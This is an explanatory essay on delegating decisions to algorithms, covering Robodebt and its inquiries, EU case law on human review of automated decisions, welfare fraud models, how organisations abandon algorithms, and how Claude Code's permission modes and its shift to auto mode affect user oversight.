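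The Human Services director developing the proposal also asked the department's own lawyers whether the system could apply its result automatically if a person failed to respond. He did not ask whether averaging was lawful, and their advice of January 14 did not mention it. Eight days later, a colleague drafted a question about this, but the director told her to "just hold on this at the moment" because he thought the existing policy advice made them safe. An official could therefore have said truthfully that lawyers had advised on the proposal, although they had not considered its main legal weakness.

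The staff had also tried averaging on past records. In one analysis it produced an overpayment in 94 percent of cases, and in another it increased debts by 13 percent. These calculations helped estimate how much money the scheme would claim, but could not show whether people owed it.

In late December 2014 Scott Morrison became Minister for Social Services. He asked Human Services for ways to protect the welfare system's integrity, and its officials put averaging forward. The drafts that the investigators obtained show how the description changed as it moved toward Cabinet:

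| Document, 2015 | Averaging | Need for new legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Draft brief, January 15 | Described as "income smoothing" | Possible |
| Revised description of the proposal, January 22 | No mention | No mention |
| Brief to Morrison, February 12 | No mention by name | Needed, according to Social Services |
| Edited draft of the Cabinet paper, February 27 | Says the way of assessing income will not change | None |

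The warning about legislation went back into the brief because Social Services insisted on it. But the brief also said that Human Services could clean up past errors under existing arrangements, and that new laws would strengthen that work. On February 20, Morrison agreed that the departments should develop the proposals and continue working on the policy and legislative changes. Their mandate at that stage was to design the scheme and work out what legal changes it needed.

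Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, testified that around February 25 her counterpart at Human Services told her the minister wanted to proceed without new legislation. Wilson took advice and replied that the government could not change how it calculated income without new legislation.

On February 27, Mark Withnell, the general manager at Human Services who oversaw the proposal, told two Social Services officials that a revised version would not use averaging to calculate debts. He then had his staff edit the draft Cabinet paper. They deleted a sentence explaining that the system would spread income evenly over the period of employment, and wrote instead that the new approach would not change how the department assessed income or calculated overpayments. They also marked on the checklist that the proposal needed no legislation.

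They left the number of cases at 866,857. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, investigators would have needed about 43 years to review them. Anyone who compared the two figures could have seen that the department must be planning to calculate debts differently. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed averaging had been dropped.

Social Services' lawyers warned on March 4 that the package would need at least some new legislation. An official passed the warning on to Human Services the next morning, but no one changed the paper. A separate email about legislation reached the director three days late because a budget officer had not forwarded it, and another apparently never reached him. On March 6, the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's own law firm, gave Human Services more favorable advice: the constitutional risk was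 low, and no legislation was needed to authorize the spending. That advice did not cover whether averaging was lawful. The director later testified that he had understood the difference, but a Cabinet minister reading that no legislation was needed might not have. The Royal Commission recommended that such papers state whether a proposal needs new law to be carried out lawfully, as distinct from new law to authorize spending, and that departments attach any legal advice on the question.

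The Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the measure on March 25. It was one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio, and the prime minister's department had wanted its text cut to three pages. The text left out the averaging and Social Services' advice that averaging was contrary to the law. Much like Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior, the committee had formal authority over the scheme but had not been told about its central feature.

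The government wanted savings, and Human Services estimated that this proposal would bring in more than $1 billion, so officials were not imposing the scheme on reluctant ministers. Marise Payne, the Minister for Human Services, took notes of a discussion on February 2 that include the question of what the department could do without having to legislate. The Royal Commission wrote of the lengths to which public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". In practice, the officials who wrote the paper decided the details, but they wrote what they thought ministers wanted to approve.

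### How the scheme survived its reviewers

Human Services ran pilots in 2015 in which only about 40 percent of people made contact, so it could expect averaging to decide most cases once the system was automatic. Nobody properly evaluated the pilots before the full launch in September 2016. By January 27, 2017, according to the department's figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76 percent of those the online system had processed.

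By then newspapers were running many stories about false debts, and Human Services paused the system to fix some of its faults. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about the government, began to examine the scheme, including whether it was legal. Social Services got a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that the government could use averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or case. The department gave this opinion to the Ombudsman and withheld the one from 2014.

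When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, senior officials handed over the 2014 opinion but said that Human Services had since resolved the legal concern by changing the process so that people could correct the data. In fact, the proposal had always given people that opportunity. In April 2017 the Ombudsman, who depended on the departments for his evidence, reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the legal requirements. Ministers and officials then made the scheme harder to stop by citing his report against anyone who questioned it, including a Senate committee.

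Some members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services followed their directions in the individual cases but kept using averaging on everyone else. It also failed to refer the decisions to Social Services for a possible appeal, as it should have. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt could not easily learn about them. In August 2018 Social Services received a draft opinion from an outside law firm that averaging was not permissible. It never asked the firm to finalize the opinion and took no action on it.

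Two court cases in 2019 ended the practice. In the first, Human Services recalculated the woman's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. He advised in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the same period. Social Services' own lawyer had identified the problem almost five years earlier. The government settled the second case, accepting a court declaration that averaging was not enough to prove a debt. In November it announced that it would stop raising debts from averaging alone. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

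### What the two bodies found about individuals

The Royal Commission named six people in a sealed chapter of its 2023 report and referred them to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first decided not to investigate. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a deputy commissioner took over and began an investigation in April 2025.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission published its conclusions in March 2026. It found that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officers while the departments were preparing the Cabinet submission. It found the same of Wilson, for intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four, Morrison, Human Services secretary Kathryn Campbell, the department's chief counsel Annette Musolino, and senior Social Services official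 Catherine Halbert, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

The sealed chapter had taken a harsher view of several of them. It said, for example, that Morrison had been warned that averaging was contrary to the legislation, and that he took no step to make sure the departments followed the recommendation he had signed. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which strongly objects to the outcome, reports that the anti-corruption body responded that Morrison had been entitled to rely on departmental advice that the scheme was legal, and did not accept that he should have realized the proposal was misleading.

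The two bodies were partly answering different questions. The Royal Commission had to explain how the government came to adopt an unlawful scheme, while the anti-corruption body had to decide whether particular people had acted corruptly, and a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt. Their accounts of the officials are harder to reconcile. If Withnell misled his colleagues at Social Services by telling them that averaging had been dropped, some of them may have believed it, although the Royal Commission had thought it incredible that anyone closely involved could have.

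It seems fair that a minister can rely on what officials tell him, since he can't check every proposal himself. But if relying on their papers protects the person who approves a system from blame, he has less reason to ask what the papers leave out.

The anti-corruption body referred nobody for prosecution. It concluded there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offense beyond reasonable doubt, partly because criminal courts could not use key admissions made during its investigation.

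### When a person's involvement counts as a decision

Robodebt calculated debts with as little human involvement as possible. European courts have dealt with harder cases, in which a company insists that one of its employees made the decision. Who decided matters because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it allows exceptions, the person's rights include obtaining human intervention and contesting the decision.

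The EU's data protection authorities have said that human involvement must be meaningful, because otherwise a company could avoid all this by having an employee click "confirm". *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch legal commentary, summarizes their test as requiring more than symbolic involvement, by a person with the authority and competence to change the decision.

On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test in three cases that drivers, supported by a British drivers' union, had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one case, Uber had accused drivers of fraud and permanently closed their accounts, which cost them much of their income. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of that ruling, notes that nobody from Uber had contacted the drivers personally or heard their side.

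Uber argued that its software only flagged possible fraud and that employees of its risk team in Kraków then investigated each case by hand. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, two of them made the decision under internal protocols. The court was not convinced that this review was much more than symbolic. It pointed out that Uber had given no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a warning and a temporary block, then used that conversation to decide whether to close the account.

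The court therefore expected the company to supply evidence of what reviewers had done. A job title, a protocol and a second signature were not enough. If the hypothetical benefits agency faced such a claim, it would be in a weak position if it could show only that an investigator had signed off on each of 1,000 high scores. Records showing that investigators had called the claimants, checked their documents and cleared 150 of them would make its case much stronger. The agency would need to keep those records from the start.

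Besides asking about the closed accounts, the drivers wanted to know how the companies' algorithms worked. They asked how Uber matched drivers with passengers and set fares, and about the "fraud probability score" that Ola gave its drivers. According to WageIndicator's summary of the Ola case, they also asked about an "earning profile" and the allocation of rides. The drivers' lawyer had won part of the case against Ola in a lower court in March 2021. He told the UK Human Rights Blog (2021) that, to his knowledge, it was the first court to find that workers were subject to automated decision-making as the GDPR defines it.

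The companies argued that answering would reveal trade secrets. The appeal court ruled that refusing completely was neither necessary nor proportionate, because the companies could explain a good deal without revealing everything. It required them to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weight, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. Uber did not comply in time. In October 2023 the court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

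Metikoš calls the rulings a partial victory for the drivers, because the court gave this right only to people subject to fully automated decisions. Under this reading, if a competent employee makes the decision but relies heavily on a score, the person affected gets no explanation of the score. Metikoš prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted such a request even though the decision was not fully automated. Oddly, under the Dutch court's reading, a company that replaces a symbolic reviewer with a real one improves its decisions but owes people less information about its algorithm.

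### SCHUFA's argument that the bank decides

In the Amsterdam cases, the software and the reviewers belonged to the same company, but the SCHUFA case, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in December 2023, involved two companies. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her information about the score and delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that the banks made the decisions and that it only supplied them with information.

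If the court had accepted this, the woman would have had nobody to ask how SCHUFA had calculated her score. The bank had made the decision but did not know, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her. The court avoided this by ruling that the score itself counts as the decision if the bank relies on it heavily. It left the German court to apply the ruling to the facts and decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

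The ruling could matter to any organization that sells scores, including the vendors that supply public agencies. It also raises the question of how to measure a score's influence. Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 applications with low SCHUFA scores and each reject 985. At one bank, loan officers glance at the score and reject the application within a minute. At the other, they study the applicant's income and debts and usually reject the application too. The rejection rates are identical, but only the first bank has handed over the decision. A court could learn more by asking officers at both banks to judge a sample of these applications with the scores removed. If the second bank's officers still rejected nearly all of them, the score would not have determined the result.

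The Court of Justice returned to trade secrets in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-scoring company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check had rated her credit as too poor. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result, and that a mathematical formula alone would not be enough. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

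### What compelled documents add to interviews

The Royal Commission obtained more than 958,000 documents from the Australian government and heard 115 witnesses. The anti-corruption body questioned the six people and 33 other witnesses in private hearings over 35 days. Researchers who depend on an organization's consent could not expect this kind of access.

Documents are most useful when an honest interview would mislead. On January 22, 2015, a Social Services manager explained to Withnell in a conference call why averaging alone could not prove an overpayment. The manager did not expect to see the proposal again. At 4:27 that afternoon, Withnell sent his superior a new description of the same proposal, without the word "averaging". A researcher who interviewed the manager that evening would still have recorded that Social Services had stopped it. Neither department's staff could have given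 a full account, because each saw only part of the correspondence.

Drafts also preserve decisions that people may not remember as decisions. Few officials would volunteer, years later, that a colleague had drafted a question for the lawyers and never sent it. An investigator who has both the question and the reply can ask the director why he held the question back.

Even with this much power, an inquiry does not settle everything. Withnell remembered saying at the February 27 meeting that the new version would not use averaging, and one of the Social Services officials there remembered him saying it. A colleague who had come with Withnell did not hear it and said he would have been surprised to. The anti-corruption body accepted that Withnell had said it, partly because of what happened before and after the meeting. The claim that Morrison wanted to avoid legislation rests on what Wilson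 said another official told her. In an email the next day, that official wrote only that the minister had agreed to continued work on policy and legislation.

A missing document can be just as hard to interpret. According to the sealed chapter, Campbell told an employee of the consulting firm PwC in 2017 not to deliver a written report that might have exposed the scheme's unlawfulness. PwC later gave the anti-corruption body eight documents, none of which recorded such an instruction. That could be because she never gave it or because she gave it in conversation. The Royal Commission recommended standards for documenting important decisions and discussions, but these would help future investigators only if officials followed them. Several of the Robodebt emails carried instructions not to forward them, and officials who have read about this case may use the phone to avoid leaving a written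 record.

### Why the record consists mostly of failures

Governments rarely set up commissions to study systems that worked. The Robodebt inquiry began only after the false debts had become a national scandal and the government had lost in court and been voted out. The Uber and Ola drivers had lost income and had a union's support. Someone who loses an afternoon's work because of an algorithm is unlikely to spend years in court over it.

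Many failures also never lead to a court ruling. An organization that expects to lose can give the claimant what she wants and keep the system running for everyone else, as Human Services tried to do in 2019. For several years it had done much the same at the tribunal, whose unpublished decisions left little public record. Judging by court rulings alone, Robodebt would have seemed to have no serious legal problems before 2019.

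Hindsight also makes the warnings about averaging look decisive, because averaging turned out to be unlawful. In early 2015 they were a few emails among many, and some were hedged. Busy officials receive warnings about plenty of proposals that turn out to be fine. That does not excuse those who deleted the warnings, but it makes it harder to judge how alert a reasonable approver should have been.

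The inquiries therefore give strong evidence of how this approval went wrong, but very little evidence of how often such approvals go wrong. The Expenditure Review Committee considered 50 other proposals from the same portfolio. If an auditor compared those proposals with the departments' legal advice and found that 20 had also left out serious doubts, Robodebt would look like the result of a budget process that routinely hid legal risks from Cabinet. If none had, the explanation would lie more with the people who wrote the Robodebt proposal.

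## How delegation grows or is withdrawn over time

Robodebt greatly expanded an old method in a single launch, but other systems grow gradually after they are approved. Koops describes function creep as a series of steps that each look like more of the same, until the system is doing something different in kind. He also calls such a change contestable, because people who complain of function creep are asking for a debate they think is overdue.

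A reply published by the AI Now Institute objects that his definition treats creep as an exception. It argues that algorithmic systems normally expand, because being adaptable to new uses is one of their core features. If so, approvers should expect requests for new uses and settle in advance who will decide on them.

An organization can also extend a system's use openly. To tell this from drift, an investigator needs to know when the use changed and whether someone with the authority to extend the mandate approved the change beforehand. Suppose the debt office at the hypothetical benefits agency starts receiving fraud scores on March 10. If the director agreed to this in writing on March 1, after seeing how well the scores predict unpaid debts, she extended the mandate. If she signed in September because the data feed already existed, the use had drifted and she approved it afterward.

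Changes that are each properly approved can add up to a larger change that nobody considered as a whole. The agency's analyst might lower the threshold for investigation from 80 to 70 in five steps of two points. Each step looks minor, but together they more than double the investigators' caseload.

### A prison risk score reaches the courtroom

Wisconsin's corrections department used COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, to help decide how to supervise and treat offenders. Its staff also included COMPAS scores in the reports the department prepares for judges to read before sentencing. In 2013 a judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison on charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and cited his high risk scores at the hearing. Loomis's report included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should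 be.

Loomis appealed. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required the reports to carry written warnings that the company kept its method secret, that nobody had completed a validation study on Wisconsin's population, that some studies had questioned whether the tool overrated the risk posed by minority offenders, and that the tool's developers had intended it for the corrections department's decisions.

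The court therefore approved the new purpose after judges had begun using the scores, and without any local evidence that the scores worked. Its warnings give judges reasons to distrust a score but no way to tell how much to discount it. The trial judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. That may be true, but as with the banks that used SCHUFA's scores, we can't tell from the outcome alone how much the score influenced it.

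### The UK's model for benefit advances

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was more open about expanding from one use to several. People who claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people, can ask for an advance to cover bills until their first payment. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public transparency record, a machine-learning model assesses the risk of these requests before the department pays them. Citing the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that DWP began using such a model in 2021-22 and that caseworkers review the claims it flags. It also reports that DWP had piloted similar models for other parts of Universal Credit, covering people living together, self-employment, capital and housing.

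The new uses could be more serious for claimants than the original one, because they concern the benefit itself and not just an advance. But DWP ran pilots, and its auditor knew about them, so this looks more like an approved extension than drift. It is less clear who approved it. The transparency record lists the Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service as the team responsible for the advances model, but that team did not necessarily decide to try the method elsewhere.

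DWP told members of parliament in a letter that it had no formal program of random checks to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent, which left an important gap in the evidence for the original model. It instead inferred the cost of this fraud from wider statistics, at £20 million to £85 million in 2021-22 and £0 to £60 million in 2024-25. These ranges overlap, so they do not prove that fraud fell.

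DWP's model is three times as effective as manual sampling at identifying high-risk claims, according to Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud*. If staff picked 1,000 claims by hand and found ten high-risk ones, the model would find 30 in a selection of the same size. This is a useful improvement, but without random checks DWP can't tell how many high-risk claims the model misses.

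The direct savings were small. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the model saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests for advances that staff then rejected. In 2024-25, DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. If it paid about as many in each of the other two years, staff rejected one flagged request for about every 600 advances paid.

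Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that internal documents obtained by a campaign group showed statistically significant disparities in the advances model's results. The group also found disparities in the pilot models. DWP published a fairness assessment in July 2025, more than three years after it started using the advances model. DWP considered the statistical results alongside factors such as the scale of fraud and the existing safeguards when deciding whether the model was still a reasonable and proportionate control.

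IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in the UK, later examined the model. It drew on the fairness assessment and the transparency record, both written by DWP, and on reports by the National Audit Office and the data protection regulator. As assurances accumulate, they may therefore rest on less independent testing than they appear to.

### An Australian system that stayed the same when the law changed

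An organization can delegate more to software without changing the software. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, penalizes people on unemployment benefits who repeatedly fail to do required tasks, such as attending appointments. On the third penalty, they lose four weeks of payments and must reapply. An officer at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, first considers whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the officer finds that they did not, the officer records the failure and the computer system cancels the payment.

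The system cancelled payments as soon as an officer recorded a failure. This matched the original law, under which the government "must" impose the penalty if there was no reasonable excuse. In April 2022, Parliament changed "must" to "may", so an officer now had to consider separately whether cancellation was appropriate, for example if someone missed a morning appointment but attended later that day. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that neither the software nor the officers' practice changed. The system still cancelled payments automatically, so it was now deciding a question that Parliament had given to a person, and a check for altered settings would not have revealed this.

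Nobody approved this increase in the software's power. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which is responsible for the policy, had asked for the amendment, believing it only reflected existing practice. DEWR's policy team thought its lawyers understood how the automation worked, while the lawyers thought the policy team understood what the new wording meant. The lawyers later said the wording had never been designed to support automated decisions.

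Services Australia came close to spotting the problem in April 2021, when it asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and called a meeting "critically important". It met with DEWR four days later. DEWR then wrote that the bill was intended to support existing processes, and Services Australia raised no further concerns in the records the Ombudsman saw.

The later checks could not easily have found the error. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, but could not show the Ombudsman that it tested whether those rules followed the law. Services Australia checked whether decisions had a basis in law, but its staff assumed that automatic cancellation had one. Parliament had also required DEWR's secretary, its top official, to establish a set of protections for people using digital employment services, but more than three years later the secretary had not done so.

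Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to request formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations in July without announcing it publicly. By then the agencies had made 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). First Nations people made up 46 percent of those affected but only 16 percent of the people using the employment service. By December 2025 the government had repaid 604 people an average of about $1,445 each.

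The government is restoring the powers in stages. DEWR promised in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) to add human decision-makers and remove automated decisions where the law requires it. Its *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* states that each power will resume only when the secretary is satisfied that the processes and IT systems will work lawfully. Two powers resumed on October 26, 2026, and DEWR expects the rest to follow in early 2027.

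One of the restored powers lets the agencies cancel the payments of people who do not meet a "reconnection requirement" within four weeks. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) says that the government cancelled more than 80,000 payments in one year under the returning rules before the pause, so a remaining fault could affect far more than 964 people. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the department cited IT changes and improved guidance and training. The advocacy groups say the department has not shown that these are enough. The secretary had the power to stop the system and also decides when it is safe to restart, although the department failed to notice the original error.

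### What a low override rate can mean

In 2014, Poland's labor offices began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. A computer calculated each profile from the person's answers and registration data. The government had approved the system as a tool to assist clerks, who could change the result. In *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that clerks changed fewer than one profile in 100. It suggested that they lacked time, feared having to justify a change to their supervisors, or believed the computer was objective.

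In practice, the computer decided almost every case. But the figure comes from the system's early period, so the clerks' review may have been weak from the start rather than weakening over time. Poland abandoned the profiling in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal held that the rules on what data the offices collected needed a proper basis in statute, and not because the clerks rarely overrode the computer.

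The rate did not prove that the profiles were bad, either. It depends on three quantities:

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of the computer's results that are wrong, d is the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and f is the share of correct results that they wrongly change. Many combinations of e, d and f give the same override rate. Suppose two labor offices each profile 10,000 people, and their clerks never change a correct profile.

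| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong profiles | 60 | 2,000 |
| Wrong profiles that clerks correct | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong profiles that remain | 0 | 1,940 |
| Override rate | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The monthly statistics of an office with an excellent algorithm and attentive clerks would look the same as those of an office with a bad algorithm and clerks who miss 97 percent of the errors.

A manager could tell Office A from Office B by having experienced staff profile 200 people again without seeing the computer's answer. If those staff made no mistakes, they would disagree with the final profile in none of Office A's cases and about 39 of Office B's. Real staff make mistakes and may disagree about the right profile, so the manager would need to look into the disagreements before blaming the software. Overrides can also go unrecorded, for example when a clerk who dislikes a result changes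 an answer and reruns the calculation. The Dutch intelligence officers similarly discarded predictions before their managers saw them.

The Australian figures show that a high rejection rate can also be misleading. Private employment firms report most failures to complete required tasks, and Services Australia checks the reports that could lead to a financial penalty. It investigated 18,170 of these reports between April 2022 and July 2024 and rejected 27 percent. But its officers checked only whether people had a reasonable excuse. Nobody decided whether cancellation was appropriate, and one could not tell that from the rejection rate.

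Services Australia also found that 51 percent of the 3,820 people it assessed between July and September 2024 were not capable of meeting the requirements the firms had set for them. In 60 percent of those cases, the main reason was information the person had newly disclosed. An overturn rate can therefore reflect new information as well as poor judgment by the first reviewer. The Ombudsman could not establish how DEWR used these rates to supervise the firms.

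### How organizations abandon algorithms

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 algorithms that critics wanted organizations to abandon. Organizations had abandoned 24 of them by the time of the study. The researchers built a timeline for each case from news articles, court documents and other public sources, and identified six phases.

In the discovery phase, the public learns that an algorithm exists or does harm. Critics then gather more evidence (diagnosis), publicize it (dissemination) and confront the algorithm's owner (dialogue). The owner or a public authority decides whether to repair the algorithm, leave it alone or abandon it. In the last phase, death, the owner winds it down and may have to deal with the algorithm's past decisions. The phases can repeat or overlap, and some cases skip one or more.

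Owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems, often after public criticism. Oregon had spent four years piloting a tool that predicted child maltreatment when the Associated Press published a story about it. A US senator asked the state's human services department about racial bias, and two weeks after the story the department decided to stop using the tool. The tool's performance had presumably not worsened, but the officials in charge now had to defend it in public.

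Critics could also produce their own evidence. When Missouri planned to use an algorithm to allocate home care, legal aid groups and researchers had nurses fill out assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate the algorithm's effects. They could do this because the state had published its plans in advance. By contrast, Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing for over a year before the public found out.

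Courts and regulators can stop a system against its owner's wishes, but Johnson and colleagues found that this took much longer, often several years. Lawyers for people receiving home care in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice to secure a settlement. In Arkansas, three people whose care an algorithm had cut received $460,000 between them, while hundreds of others received nothing. The state paid the whole amount, so the algorithm's developer had little financial reason to change it.

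Organizations also found it harder to abandon an algorithm that other work depended on. They could switch off a chatbot quickly, but when a court ruling took away an algorithm for allocating care, officials had to scramble to train human assessors. Johnson and colleagues recommend that owners budget for a fallback in advance.

Abandoning an algorithm often did not undo its effects. In most cases where an organization had already used the algorithm, it did not reconsider the decisions made with it. Vendors also kept selling products that one customer had dropped. After Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a predictive policing program, the company changed its name and kept working with other cities. Johnson and colleagues counted an algorithm as abandoned if at least one place had stopped using it, so their 24 cases include some algorithms that were still in use elsewhere.

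### Why Amsterdam could stop after a pilot

The Amsterdam alderman responsible for welfare ended the city's benefit fraud model, Smart Check, after a pilot that compared it with the city's own caseworkers. There had been no lawsuit or scandal. According to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, the model flagged more applicants than the caseworkers did, was no better at identifying those who needed investigation, and remained biased. A council representing benefit recipients had objected to the project before the pilot.

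Bias alone had not stopped the project before the pilot. The pilot then added evidence that the model did not improve on the existing process. It isn't possible to say which finding would have been enough by itself, but together they left little reason to continue.

The alderman was also in a better position to stop than most officials in the other cases. He had formal authority over the project, the pilot had lasted only a few months, and caseworkers were still reviewing applications in the usual way. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he could easily reverse the decision. If the city had already replaced its caseworkers, it might have responded to the same results by building a third version of the model.

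### Histories that nobody records

Johnson and colleagues chose their 40 cases partly because enough public information was available to study them. They also looked specifically for algorithms that people had campaigned against. So although 24 of the 40 systems were abandoned, it doesn't follow that organizations stop 60 percent of harmful algorithms.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 systems drift beyond their mandates, critics campaign against 20 of them, and organizations abandon 12 of those 20. A researcher who studies the campaigns will find that 60 percent succeeded, but the 12 abandoned systems are only 6 percent of those that drifted. The study will omit the 800 systems that stayed within their mandates, even if some of them made better decisions than the staff they replaced. It will also omit any system that a manager quietly dropped because it was useless.

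Delegation can drift without anyone noticing. Australia's unlawful cancellations went undetected for 17 months, until lawyers found the problem by chance. Another fault in the same computer system, present since 2018, moved some people into the penalty stage before anyone had finished assessing whether they could meet their requirements. DEWR found it in May 2024.

To get a better estimate, researchers would have to choose systems before knowing how they turned out. They could draw a random sample from a government register, record each system's mandate at launch, and return three years later to compare that mandate with the system's settings, data feeds and a sample of reviewed files. They would also have to include systems that nobody had complained about and systems missing from the register.

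## Usage records from AI coding agents

AI coding agents write, change and run software on a developer's behalf. The companies that sell them can count millions of approvals, because their software records each time a user approves or refuses an action, while researchers who follow a government system for years see only a few. Much of the public data on how people supervise coding agents comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code.

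### How an agent asks permission

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent stops for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In the example in Anthropic's documentation, the permission prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite") and the exact command. The user can refuse, approve the command once, or approve it and tell the agent not to ask again about commands of that kind. On some prompts, the user can also switch to auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions instead.

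When a developer approves a command in Claude Code and tells it not to ask again, Claude Code saves the answer as a rule for that project. The rule still applies if the developer starts a different task there months later, unless somebody deletes it.

Developers can also write such rules, or choose a bypass mode that skips nearly all prompts, which Anthropic recommends only on isolated machines. An administrator can set rules and a starting mode for the whole organization, and can disable auto mode or bypass mode. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the administrator can also let auto mode do more by listing the company servers and storage that the classifier should trust, or restrict it by requiring a person's approval before the agent publishes code. Anthropic controls the classifier's built-in rules and the starting mode for everyone who hasn't chosen one.

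### More automatic approval, but also more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is based on an analysis of millions of interactions with the company's models. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of them. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

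Anthropic concluded that new users approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It argues that effective oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, and that a rule requiring approval of every action could slow people down without making anyone safer.

The same figures could also mean that users supervise less. Experienced users still let about 91 percent of turns run without interruption. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* described the result as more freedom for the agent without much more intervention. People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety. In 32 percent of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of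 the five reasons Anthropic listed was specifically that an action looked dangerous.

The most experienced users may also have wanted more automation than others from the start. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions when it published the analysis had averaged about five a day. Anthropic notes that some of the increase may reflect people adjusting the product to their preferences, since manual approval was the default. It also notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

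Whether users can interrupt an agent instead of approving each action depends partly on whether they can undo its mistakes. A developer who sees the agent rewriting the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version, but she can't recall an email it has sent to a customer. Only 0.8 percent of actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models appeared irreversible, though one of Anthropic's own models made that estimate. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would still take about eight irreversible ones, and a user who only watches might notice them too late.

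### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the March announcement of the feature, described the existing default of asking about every file change and command as "purposefully conservative". Users had to turn auto mode on themselves. Within about six months, it had become the default for nearly everyone:

| Date in 2026 | Who was affected | Starting mode if nobody chose one |
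|---|---|---|
| March 24 | Team plan customers, as a research preview | Manual |
| July 10 | All Claude Code users, as a finished feature | Manual |
| August 14 | Pro, Max and Team plans | Auto |
| September 25 | Customers using Claude through other cloud providers | Auto |
| September 28 | Every plan and provider | Auto |

Anthropic made this decision. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), dated August 7, names the employees who wrote the announcement but not who approved the change. Customers on the Pro, Max and Team plans had one week's notice. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through its API or another company's cloud kept manual approval for the time being so that their administrators could review the change. According to Anthropic's release notes (2026), the September changes came about seven weeks after the announcement.

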